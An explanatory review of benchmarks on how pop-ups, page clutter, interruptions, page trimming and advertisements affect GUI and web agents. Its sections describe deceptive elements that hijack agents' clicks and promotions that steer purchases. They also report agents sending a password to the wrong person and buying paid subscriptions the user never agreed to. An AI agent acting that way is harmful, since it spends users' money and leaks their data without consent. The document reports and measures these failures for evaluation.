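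## How do pop-ups, banners and notifications derail agents that use screens?

An agent that uses a screen can't choose what appears on it, whereas a coding agent can leave an irrelevant file unopened. A pop-up often covers what the agent needs and may respond to a click meant for something else. In one recent test on phones, a single pop-up lowered the success rate of the strongest models by about ten percentage points, while people did just as well with it as without it.

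### One action on a simulated screen

Much of the early evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who made 1,198 simulated screens in 2024. Of these, 662 had pop-up boxes, 250 showed search results including a fake one, 176 showed product recommendations including an invented product, and 110 showed a chat window in which two accounts discussed how to do something the user hadn't asked for. They tested ten models, each taking one action per screen.

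GPT-4o took the distracted action in 9.1% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14.3%, and GLM-4v, the worst of the ten models, in 28.4%. These averages weight each kind of scene equally, but the rates varied a good deal between scenes. For example, GPT-4o followed the fake search result on 2.4% of screens and the chat messages on 19.1%.

A model might follow a pop-up because it can't find the right button, or because it finds the button and still prefers the offer. To separate these causes, Ma and colleagues gave the models a list of the available actions along with the screenshot. These are some of the results for pop-ups:

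| Model | Input | Correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | Screenshot | 6.6% | 2.2% | 91.2% |
| | With list | 78.3% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| | With list | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| | With list | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |

Invalid actions became rarer because the list turned the task into a multiple-choice question. A model that would have given an answer matching nothing on the screen now had to pick a real option, and some of those options belonged to the pop-up. This can explain SeeClick's results but not GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's invalid actions fell by only 6 points while its distracted actions rose by 19, so the list also made its choices worse.

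One of Ma and colleagues' examples suggests why. The user wants to put an iPhone 11 in the shopping cart, and a pop-up offers a Samsung phone. The agent can click a cross to close the pop-up, click "Add to Cart", or enter an email address. The last two serve the pop-up, but "Add to Cart" also repeats words from the user's request, while the cross has no obvious connection to buying an iPhone. A model that looked carefully at the layout would see that the button adds the Samsung. Ma and colleagues think the models reasoned mainly from text and gave the layout too little weight.

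The list didn't always increase distraction. On the search screens, it cut GLM-4v's distracted actions from 36.4% to 3.2%, presumably because that model had trouble reading the results in the picture.

Agents usually meet a pop-up partway through a task, so testing them on a screen with no history is also artificial. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore freezes an agent's situation just before a risky decision, including its instructions and earlier actions. In the pop-up setting, the risk comes from advertisements, surveys or notifications related to the site's subject. The agent chooses its next action, and another model judges whether that action is faithful to the instructions, the history and the screen. Like Ma and colleagues' test, this one stops after a single action, so it can't show whether an agent would have recovered.

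### Whole tasks on cluttered screens

*RealGUINoise* lets agents continue after a mistake. Of its 207 tasks, 172 use working copies of websites such as Amazon, YouTube and the BBC, and 35 use Android apps. Agents attempt each task on a clean version and on a version with one of 42 kinds of disturbance. Many of these are clutter, including consent banners, promotions, embedded frames, fake search bars and notifications. Others are delays and altered controls, so the overall figures don't measure the effect of clutter alone.

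The study compares seven agent frameworks, the software that shows a model the screen and carries out its actions. Six of them ran GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use ran Claude Opus 4.8. The rate of succeeding at least once in three attempts fell for all seven, by a relative 13.8% to 78.6%. Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate under both conditions, but it dropped from 85.6% to 71.4%.

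The framework mattered a great deal. OpenManus and WebVoyager both ran GPT-5.5 on the web tasks, but OpenManus had the smallest relative drop, 13.8%, while WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, a relative drop of about 43%. A result for GPT-5.5 with pop-ups would therefore mean little to a reader who didn't know which framework ran the model.

The largest drop was on phones, where the sample was only 35 tasks. The two mobile frameworks, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each solved 14 tasks without the disturbances. With them, Mobile-Agent-E solved 9 and AppAgent solved 3. AppAgent's loss is too large to attribute to chance, because an exact McNemar test gives *p* of at most 0.013 regardless of which individual tasks changed. Mobile-Agent-E's loss could be chance, since its *p* is at least 0.06.

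These losses can be broken down using the relative drops for each category. Of the 14 tasks that each framework solved under clean conditions, 8 were in the visual category, which consists of a dimmed screen, smaller text, a rotated screen and a full-screen promotion. In that category, successes fell to 7 for Mobile-Agent-E and 3 for AppAgent. The other 6 tasks involved incoming calls, notifications and an on-screen keyboard, and successes fell to 2 for Mobile-Agent-E and 0 for AppAgent. Neither framework solved any task with an incoming call or a notification that drops down over the app.

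An embedded frame, which shows one web page in a window inside another, as many advertisements do, was just as damaging on websites. Agents solved none of the tasks that they could solve without it. Blurring the whole page and removing its colour had almost no effect, so competing content may do more harm than a page that is hard to see. But the main text counts 42 kinds of disturbance and an appendix describes 46 (39 for websites and seven for phones), which leaves only four or five tasks for each kind. That is too few to measure the harm from embedded frames reliably, though a total loss is a reason to test them further.

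The broader categories don't help much with this question because they don't separate clutter from other changes to the page. Visual disturbances caused a relative drop of 16.0%, but that category includes unusual fonts as well as consent banners and video advertisements.

### Detours that end in success

Some clutter made agents take a very different route even when they finished the task. Among pairs of runs that both succeeded in *RealGUINoise*, the average trajectory difference was 1.60 for a pop-up with a tiny close button, 1.48 for a misleading video thumbnail and 1.40 for a fake search bar. A difference of 1.5 on a task that normally takes four steps means six changed, missing or extra steps.

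Agents also take detours on ordinary screens. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on 169 tasks in real phone apps with no added clutter, and 51.24% of the successful runs contained a detour or a loop. So part of the difference between a clean run and a cluttered one would have occurred anyway. Adding a shadow to the text on a page, which should hardly affect an agent, gave an average difference of 0.24. If that is roughly the normal variation, the tiny close button and the fake search bar caused most of the differences recorded with them.

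### Clicks that the judge counted as unsafe

*RealGUINoise* also reports the share of attempts with no unsafe action or consequence. Among the five web frameworks, this share fell most for Claude Computer Use, from 98.6% on clean tasks to 78.6% with the disturbances. The smallest fall was 3.2% in relative terms. Both phone frameworks scored 100% on the clean tasks, but with the disturbances Mobile-Agent-E scored 80.0% and AppAgent 54.3%.

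The near-perfect scores on clean pages aren't surprising, because those pages contain little that could lead an agent into trouble. The scores on cluttered pages also need careful reading, because some deceptive elements lead to a page that displays "You are hijacked!", and reaching that page counts as unsafe. An agent that goes straight back gets the same mark as one that does something worse. Claude Computer Use did something that counted as unsafe in about a fifth of its attempts, but the score doesn't show how many of those would have harmed a user.

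These deceptive elements are also borderline cases of benign distractors, because someone who makes an advertisement look like a search bar means to mislead visitors, though not AI agents in particular.

### Ten steps and a model as judge

Each agent had only ten steps per attempt, so one that made a wrong turn may have run out of steps while recovering. With a higher limit, some of the recorded failures would probably have been delays instead. Ten steps also allow more actions in some frameworks than in others, because some let an agent take several actions in a single step.

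GPT-5.5 scored each attempt for success and safety. In a pilot study, its scores matched human judgements 94.4% of the time for success and 97.2% for safety, but these percentages could come from a sample as small as 36. Many of the scoring errors should cancel out when the same model scores both the clean and the cluttered runs, unless clutter makes the recordings harder to judge.

The seven frameworks differ simultaneously in how they see the screen, click and plan, so *RealGUINoise* treats its comparisons between designs as exploratory. It shows convincingly that ordinary disturbances lower success in a range of current systems, but it can't reliably estimate how much one consent banner lowers it.

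### One pop-up on a phone

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, come closer to isolating a pop-up's effect. Their benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 phone tasks and ten kinds of trouble, most of which aren't clutter. In one kind, a single pop-up appears at an unpredictable point in the task. It may be a permission request, a dialog box in the middle of the screen, a notification banner or a full-screen advertisement. The agents get 15% more steps than usual, so closing the pop-up shouldn't put them over the limit. These are some of the success rates, with three attempts per task:

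| | No pop-up | One pop-up | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 10.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7% | 59.3% | 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 28.0% | 1.7 |

All 16 models did worse with the pop-up, and the median drop was about 11 points. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent result, but it could account for the smallest drops, such as UI-TARS's, which was only four tasks.

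Gan and colleagues conclude that, overall, models trained to reason before acting are no more robust than their ordinary versions across the ten kinds of trouble. With pop-ups alone, however, the reasoning version lost less in three of the four pairs tested. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, lost 3.4 points with reasoning and 14.0 without it. The exception was one GUI-Owl pair, in which the reasoning version lost more.

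They also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that complete the task. Practice on ordinary tasks raised both models' success without pop-ups by more than six points but did little for their success with them. Practice with pop-ups helped more:

| Training | GUI-Owl-7B with a pop-up | UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.2% | 28.0% |
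| Ordinary tasks | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| Tasks with pop-ups | 54.2% | 36.4% |
| Tasks with all ten kinds of trouble | 46.2% | 30.1% |

After training on the various kinds of trouble, GUI-Owl still solved only 69.5% of the ordinary tasks on average. If the pop-ups in training and testing came from the same 92 templates, some of the gains may have come from the models learning what those particular pop-ups look like.

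In an earlier attempt, Ma and colleagues marked the user's goal with a special symbol and trained a small Llama model to follow whichever instruction carried it, without any practice on screens. Distracted actions in the chat scenes fell from 61.8% to 53.6%, but with pop-ups they rose from 54.3% to 55.7%. They suggest that a clearer goal helps a model find the button that matches it, but closing a pop-up matches almost no goal.

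### Interruptions and ordinary bad luck

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 152 tasks in popular Android apps. It interrupted them with battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi connections, permission requests and update prompts. It also included some app crashes, which aren't benign distractors. An interruption appears when certain words are on the screen. For example, a location request comes up in a map app.

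Chen and colleagues report each model's success rates and the share of its clean successes that it kept. From these percentages one can work out how many tasks changed in each direction:

| Model | Solved without interruptions | Solved with them | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
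| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |

GPT-4o failed 35 tasks when interrupted that it had solved without interruptions, a third of its clean successes. It also solved 22 tasks only when interrupted. Interruptions such as a battery warning are unlikely to have helped, so those 22 successes probably reflect variation between runs. The difference between 35 and 22 isn't significant by the McNemar test (*p* ≈ 0.11). Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss is harder to attribute to chance (*p* ≈ 0.01), and AgentCPM-GUI's split of 55 to 5 is almost certainly not due to chance.

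AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS, the two models trained specifically to operate phone interfaces, kept the smallest shares of their successes. Chen and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to recognise what is on a screen but adds little to its ability to plan. This is still a guess, because the comparison covers only two specialised models and three general ones of very different sizes.

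### From pop-up to failure

Pop-ups cause failure most simply by hiding what the agent needs. People see the box on top of the page and close it first. In another of their experiments, Ma and colleagues asked models to list everything clickable before choosing an action, and the share of GPT-4o's actions on pop-up screens that were invalid rose from 6.8% to 45.6%. The model could list the icons beside the box, but it didn't account for them being unresponsive while the box was open. It chose the icon that matched the user's goal without closing the box first.

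Agents that pick from a list of page elements, like those Vardanyan describes, may be especially prone to this mistake. The results in *RealGUINoise* fit this idea. With visual disturbances, three frameworks that click at a position in the picture had relative drops of 6.6%, 10.1% and 12.5%, while three that choose from identified elements had drops of 20.0%, 41.4% and 62.5%. However, the disturbances included changes in fonts and colours, and the two mobile figures, 12.5% and 62.5%, represent one and five lost tasks. Receiving screenshots doesn't guarantee safety, since Browser-Use, which had the 41.4% drop, receives both screenshots and the page structure.

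A pop-up can also intercept clicks or typed text. Some advertising frames are transparent, so the agent sees the right button and clicks on it, but activates the advertisement instead. In one web search in *RealGUINoise*, the agent types its query into a search box that belongs to a pop-up. Pressing Enter does nothing, and clicking the search icon leads to the page with the message "You are hijacked!" The agent goes back but ends the task without an answer. On the clean page, it had read the answer, 100 calories, from the search results.

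Agents don't always click accurately, so they can miss tiny close buttons. When Ma and colleagues showed SeeClick a pop-up, it often clicked in the extreme top right corner of the screen. It seems to have learned that close buttons are usually in a top right corner without learning to find the pop-up's corner.

A misdirected click does more damage if the agent assumes that it worked. Zhang and colleagues' *MIRAGE-Bench* has an example from a workplace chat program, though without a pop-up. An agent has to send two people their new passwords. It fails to open the second person's chat, so the screen still shows the first person's, and the agent sends the second person's password to the first person. An agent whose click landed on an invisible advertisement could make the same mistake.

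Finally, a pop-up can take the agent away from its goal even if the offer doesn't persuade it. In a shopping task in *RealGUINoise*, the agent has to search for a white dress, but it clicks a deceptive banner and the page changes. Still looking for the dress, it opens the page's code and searches it for "white dress", then for "dress". It then returns to the original tab and uses the real search box, but by then it has used all its steps.

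Agents may find it harder to complete an unrelated procedure and return to their task than to close a pop-up. Chen and colleagues noticed that agents usually dismissed an update prompt by choosing "Close", so they also tested dialogs whose only button started a longer procedure, such as "Install Now". Of the tasks it completed without a pop-up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96% when the dialog had two buttons and 41% when it had one. For AgentCPM-GUI, the share fell from 82% to 9%. The one-button dialogs make the task longer, and the two conditions cover different numbers of tasks, but the gap is very large.

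An agent's own history can mislead it after an interruption. In one run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term, because its history showed that it had already typed it. The box now contained a term recommended by the app, so the agent searched for that instead. This interruption was a crash rather than a distractor, but an update prompt or incoming call that sends the agent to another screen could make its history outdated in the same way.

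An agent also can't close everything that appears. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a map app asks for permission to use the phone's location. Refusing shuts the app down, while accepting opens the phone's settings, where the agent has to switch the permission on and then return to the map. When permission requests were added, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o still completed every task they had completed without interruptions, so they seem to have recognised that handling the request was part of the task.

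## How much of a web page does an agent need, and does cutting the rest help?

An agent needs only a small part of most web pages, but cutting the rest mainly saves time and money. Trimming rarely makes capable models much more accurate, and they can do worse if it removes something they need. Weaker models sometimes become much more accurate.

An agent that reads page code receives far more than a person sees on the screen. WorkArena is a benchmark of office tasks, such as ordering items and filtering lists, on the business platform ServiceNow. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports that its pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of code. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) collected 52 page states from real websites, and 42% of them exceeded the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o accepts. In *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026),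 a typical web search query required processing 761 kilobytes of page code to obtain the 7.1 kilobytes of text that the model used.

### The smallest removal that makes an agent fail

Enomoto and colleagues looked for the parts of a page that an agent can't do without. They split the page code into small pieces, which they count as elements. A button with the text "Submit" and the value "OK", for example, consists of three pieces: the button tag, the text and the value. The *Minimal Failure Set* is the smallest set of pieces whose removal makes the agent fail:

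*X*\* = the smallest *X* ⊆ *H* for which *f*(*X*) = 1

Here *H* is the whole page at one step of a task, and *f*(*X*) is 1 if the agent fails without *X* and 0 if it succeeds.

Testing every possible set would take up to 2^|*H*| experiments, so the researchers approximate it:

1. Three models attempt the tasks and report at each step which pieces of the page they relied on. The researchers keep the successful attempts.
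2. They go back to one step, delete all the reported pieces and run the agent again. They continue only if it fails twice.
3. They put some of the pieces back and check whether the agent still goes wrong. They repeat this until restoring any one of the remaining pieces would prevent the failure.

Most of the resulting sets contained one element, and the average was 1.93 on WorkArena and 1.50 on WebLinx, a benchmark that tests single actions on recorded websites.

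A Minimal Failure Set of one or two elements shows how easily a task breaks, but the agent may need more elements than that to complete it. Suppose that booking a room requires the date box, the hotel's name and either of two "Book" buttons. The agent needs three elements, but deleting the date box alone makes it fail, so the Minimal Failure Set has one element. If the page had a spare date box and a second copy of the name, the set would grow to two, although the agent would still need only three elements.

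Many tasks didn't fail easily. On WorkArena, only 81 of the 321 sampled steps got past the second stage. In many of the others, the agent presumably found the same information elsewhere on the page or recovered at a later step.

Some elements that an agent needs look like clutter. In one list-filtering task, the vital elements were the class names of a menu that the agent wasn't supposed to use. Class names mostly control how a page looks, but without these the agent clicked on the wrong control.

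The sets also provide a quick test of trimming methods by measuring *coverage*, the share of sets that a method leaves completely intact. Across 32 trimming settings, methods with higher coverage generally had higher success rates (rank correlations of 0.89 on WorkArena and 0.71 on WebLinx). Coverage is slightly too strict for sets of several elements, since a page that keeps one of two "Book" buttons still works but counts as a miss.

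### Four ways to trim a page

*Fixed rules* remove the same kinds of material from every page. Enomoto and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a trimming program and scored each version by how often it preserved the failure sets while cutting the page to a fifth of its length. The resulting program for WorkArena keeps buttons, links, menus and anything that shares a word with the task, and drops most styling.

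The *accessibility tree*, the outline that browsers make for screen readers, already omits most of the page's code. Enomoto and colleagues also tested a version of the page code that keeps only the elements in the tree.

*Ranking* uses keywords or embeddings to compare each page element with the task and the agent's earlier actions, then keeps the best matches. Searching for relevant tools works in a similar way.

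The fourth method *uses a model to choose* which parts of the page the agent should see. In FocusAgent, a second model reads the page and makes the selection. Prune4Web combines this method with ranking. A model supplies keywords, and a program uses them to score the elements.

These are the results with Qwen3.5-122B as the agent's model:

| What the agent saw | WorkArena success | Seconds per step | WebLinx success | Seconds per step |
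|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full page code | 48.5% | 65.7 | 14.4% | 30.0 |
| Optimised trimming program | 40.9% | 30.2 | 12.7% | 9.7 |
| Elements in the accessibility tree | 36.4% | 34.8 | 13.2% | 20.5 |
| Keyword ranking | 12.1% | 30.6 | 8.1% | 14.6 |
| Embedding ranking | 28.8% | 34.2 | 7.0% | 15.2 |
| Prune4Web | 24.2% | 79.7 | 12.2% | 52.8 |
| FocusAgent | 31.8% | 210.5 | 12.9% | 189.7 |

The accessibility-tree version kept about half of the page code, and the other trimming methods kept 10% to 30%. The times for ranking, Prune4Web and FocusAgent are averages over several lengths.

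The full page had the highest success rate of all 32 settings. The optimised program made steps 2.2 times faster on WorkArena but kept only 84% of the original success rate. On WebLinx, it made them 3.1 times faster and kept 89%. The WorkArena drop is 5 of 66 attempts and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The WebLinx drop is 1.7 points, but it comes from 300 tasks and is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). The program was also optimised on the same 33 types of WorkArena task, with different details, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar site.

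Ranking was fast but often removed something the agent needed. In one task, the agent had to set a new user's date format to "dd/MM/yyyy". That option shares no word with the request, and keyword ranking left it out even when it kept 500 elements.

FocusAgent spent 186 of its 210 seconds per step choosing which parts of the page to keep. This test put it at a disadvantage, though, because the model that chose was larger than the agent's own model and had to read the full page code.

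### A small model that selects lines

FocusAgent's developers designed it to work differently. Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025), in *FocusAgent*, start with the accessibility tree, number its lines and ask a small, cheap model which ones the agent might need. These are the success rates on WorkArena and on WebArena, which has copies of a shop, a forum and other sites:

| Agent's model | Benchmark | Full tree | Lines chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | Lines chosen by GPT-5-mini |
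|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WorkArena | 53.6% | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| | WebArena | 36.5% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WorkArena | 56.7% | 52.7% | – |
| | WebArena | 44.6% | 39.9% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | WorkArena | 27.0% | 33.9% | 38.2% |
| | WebArena | 22.0% | 22.0% | 21.8% |

Trimming removed 50% to 63% of the tree. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, it lowered the total cost, including the small model, by 16% to 30%. Each success rate has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so most of the differences could be chance, but Qwen3-235B's 11-point gain on WorkArena is too large to be chance. Qwen3-235B was the weakest of the three models, and the gain suggests that clutter had been lowering its accuracy.

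Keyword ranking did just as well in this study when it kept larger blocks of text. With 400-token blocks, GPT-4.1 completed 53.3% of the WorkArena tasks for $34, compared with $38 for FocusAgent with GPT-5-mini and $56 for the full tree. With 200-token blocks, success fell to 45.8%. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that smaller selections leave out text that the request doesn't mention but the agent needs to understand the page.

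Trimming can also hide an obstacle without removing it. In a test with hostile pop-ups, a version of FocusAgent cut the pop-up from the text, including its close button. The pop-up stayed on the page and blocked the agent's clicks, and GPT-4.1 completed 2% of the tasks, compared with 52% without the pop-up.

### Removing only duplicates

All these methods risk deleting something useful along with the clutter. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this risk by removing only repeated text and empty lines. Accessibility trees often list a button and then repeat its label as a separate line of text. The paper's rule deletes the second line and keeps the buttons, links and structure.

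They tested it with Gemini 3 Flash on four WebArena sites, running every version three times:

| Site | Tokens, limit of 10 steps | Success, 10 steps | Tokens, limit of 15 steps | Success, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | −13% | +0.5 points | −15% | +0.5 points |
| Forum | −6% | +1.9 points | −8% | 0.0 points |
| Shop administration | −17% | +2.9 points | −17% | −1.5 points |
| GitLab | −7% | −0.2 points | 0% | −1.5 points |

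Trimming saved tokens in seven of the eight comparisons, but its effects on success were small and mixed. Averaged over all 655 tasks, success rose by 1.2 points with the shorter limit and fell by 0.7 points with the longer one. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested the rule on the shopping tasks with three other agents, each with two models. Token use fell in all six cases, while success rose in three and fell in three. But duplicated text is a mild form of clutter, since it points to the right button as often as the original does.

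Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, removed a wider range of material from the accessibility trees of desktop programs and browsers, including off-screen elements and long passages of text. This alone did not change Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate of 15.6%. The rate rose to 20.7% when they also grouped the remaining elements by function and marked which ones belonged to an open dialog box. The full method cut the input to 22% of its original length, but the gain seems to have depended on the added information about layout.

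Schiepanski and Piël found that structure matters in page code too. GPT-4o identified the right elements to act on in 73% of cases when it was given a shortened page that kept some of its nesting. When they flattened the page into plain text with the buttons and links left in, it did so in 46%.

### When the agent already knows what to look for

The largest reported gain comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*. Their system divides the work into three parts. A planner looks at a screenshot and writes a small sub-task, such as "find the destination field". A model then turns the sub-task into weighted keywords, and a program scores every element on the page:

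score = sum of (keyword weight × quality of the match × importance of the place where it occurs)

In Enomoto and colleagues' version, an exact match counts 1.0 and a single matching word 0.6. Visible text counts 1.0 and a hint inside a text box 0.8. If "destination" has a weight of 40, a box with the hint "Destination" scores 40 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 32, and a link reading "Popular destination guides" scores 40 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 24. The third part of the system chooses from the 20 elements with the highest scores.

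A long page can severely impair a small model even when the model is given the correct sub-task. When the researchers supplied that sub-task, a three-billion-parameter model found the right element 88.3% of the time on trimmed pages and 46.8% of the time on untrimmed ones.

The gain nearly disappeared in whole tasks on live websites, where the planner had to work out the sub-tasks itself. The filter left GPT-4o at 42.1% and raised GPT-4o-mini from 26.3% to 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of 30 tasks, but these percentages are all multiples of one nineteenth, so GPT-4o-mini probably completed just one more task with the filter.

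### Accuracy, or time and money?

The clearest evidence that the answer depends on the model comes from *Read More, Think More* (2026), an earlier study by Enomoto, Obara and colleagues. They gave agents either the accessibility tree or the full page code on 330 WorkArena tasks. For GPT-5.1, the tree averaged about 6,700 tokens per step and the code about 56,700. These are some of the success rates:

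| Model | Accessibility tree | Full page code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

The strongest models did much better with over eight times as much text. The code included layout information that the tree lacks, such as which elements lie on top of others, and agents that read it clicked on covering elements less often. Enomoto and colleagues think this explains part of the gain, but didn't test it by removing the layout information. The smaller gpt-oss model more often tried to use elements that didn't exist.

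The full code adds useful information as well as clutter, so the overall scores can't isolate the effect of clutter. The 90 catalogue-ordering tasks isolate it better, because the extra information barely helped the strong models there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed as many of these tasks with the full code as without it, and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort completed two more, while gpt-oss-20b completed 37 fewer.

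Irrelevant page text mainly makes capable models slower and more expensive to run, but it can also make weaker models considerably less accurate. The evidence comes largely from two benchmarks, and most of the irrelevant text is inert code or repetition, which doesn't resemble the right answer the way a lookalike product would.

The cost alone is enough to matter. At $2 per million tokens, the price Kerboua and colleagues use for GPT-4.1, 50,000 extra tokens per step add $1.50 to a 15-step task. That may be worth paying if the full code raises success by 15 percentage points, but not for an order the agent would have completed anyway.

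## Do advertisements and lookalike options change what an agent picks?

Advertisements can change what an agent picks, mainly by putting a product near the top of the page. A "sponsored" label on its own makes an agent slightly less likely to choose the labeled product. Lookalike products can cause errors too, but the strongest shopping agents cope well with them when the shop isn't promoting anything.

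An agent that buys an advertised product instead of the best match still finishes the task, so the harm is easy to miss. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in simulated shops that promoted certain products, none of which was the best match for the request. Grok 4.3 bought a promoted product in 143 of 156 attempts (92%), and a score based on completed purchases would have counted all 143 as successes.

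### When is a different choice a worse one?

An advertisement can change an agent's choice without making it worse. Suppose the user asks for "a nice hotel in Porto", and the agent books the Hotel Aurora on a plain page but the Hotel Aurora Ribeira on a page that advertises it. The request gives no basis for preferring either hotel, so neither booking is an error. If the user had asked for the cheaper of the two, booking the Aurora at €142 would be an error, because the Ribeira is €134. If the user had asked for the Hotel Aurora by name, booking the Ribeira would be an error regardless of price.

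A changed choice is an error only if the user's stated preferences rank the options. Li and colleagues designed their tasks to meet this condition. Each request contains requirements, such as a price limit, and usually preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. Exactly one product in the shop meets every requirement and is also the best on every preference, so the researchers don't have to guess how much battery life the user would give up for a lighter laptop. They pair each run in a neutral shop with a run in a shop that uses promotion, and both shops have the same products, prices and facts.

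Some experiments give the agent no user preferences but make the products identical except for price, so the cheaper one is the right choice, assuming nobody wants to pay more for the same thing. When products differ in several ways and the user has stated no preference, an experiment can show that an agent is easily swayed but not that it chose badly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier studies of sponsorship, which measured what a model selected and not how much the user benefited.

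### Advertisements for hotels and newspapers

An agent can ignore an advertisement, use it as information, or be diverted by it. For example, an agent booking a hotel uses an advertisement as information if it notes the advertised discount and then compares that hotel with others. It has been diverted if it books the advertised hotel even though another suits the user better. The agent may click on the advertisement in either case, so you can't tell the two apart from clicks alone.

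Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, ran an early experiment on a hotel-booking site they had built. Four agents attempted ten tasks ten times each, including "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday". A banner advertised the Boutique Hotel L'Amour, a luxury hotel in Paris with a Valentine's discount, and there was also a sponsored hotel among the ordinary listings. In a second version, the banner was a picture with a button on top, so its text was no longer in the page code. These are the results for each set of 100 runs:

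| Agent | Banner | Banner clicks | Sponsored listing clicks | Bookings through the banner | All bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 59 | 12 | 56 | 84 |
| | Picture | 18 | 44 | 17 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | 59 | 0 | 51 | 70 |
| | Picture | 27 | 1 | 26 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Text | 29 | 3 | 29 | 43 |
| | Picture | 47 | 4 | 47 | 70 |
| OpenAI Operator | Text | 47 | 20 | – | 100 |

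The agents didn't ignore the advertisements, but the experiment can't show how often the advertisements changed their choices. Eight of the ten tasks asked for a romantic or Valentine's holiday and another asked for a hotel in Paris, so the advertised hotel was often a good answer. Stöckl and Nitu also didn't test a version of the site without advertisements. When the user asked for a cheap holiday, the three models other than Operator chose an unadvertised hotel at €139 a night in 90% to 100% of runs.

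Click counts can understate a banner's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's banner clicks fell from 59 to 27 with the picture banner. But in another 24 runs it picked the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings, and its stated reasons included the banner's content each time.

One comparison suggests that an advertisement changed the agent's choice. Stöckl and Nitu put the Valentine's Day keyword into the picture of the sponsored hotel and repeated the two Valentine's tasks. Operator had chosen the L'Amour in all 20 runs before the change. Afterward, it chose the L'Amour in 7 runs and the sponsored hotel in 12. The switch wasn't an error, because the requests didn't rank these hotels.

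A follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), tested the same four agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. In the tasks that involved subscribing or entering a prize draw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked a strip labelled "Order Now" 29 times and the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page 11 times. GPT-4o clicked the strip 17 times and the link 23 times. No agent clicked the picture banners at the sides, which led to the same subscription page.

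The agents clicked banners only when the researchers added readable labels or real buttons. When each side banner had a button, the agent used the left one in every run. Three of the agents relied mainly on page code, which contains almost no information about an unlabelled picture, so they may have failed to recognise the banners rather than resisted them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Operator works from screenshots and ignored the side banners too.

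In another test, the user asked the agent to enter any prize draw it found, but entering required a paid newspaper subscription. The researchers supplied fictitious card details for such tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70%. The agents arguably followed the request, but the user hadn't agreed to pay for a subscription.

### What sways a choice between two products?

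Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents two product pages from an online shop and asked them to put the better product in the cart. The pairs differed in price and rating. The researchers also varied the order and added a sentence to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" In further runs they made the ratings equal, and then the prices too. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people chose from the original pairs.

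The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a model chose a product:

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal price and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 | +53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 | +56 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +81 | +12 | +9 | +39 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
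| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 | – |

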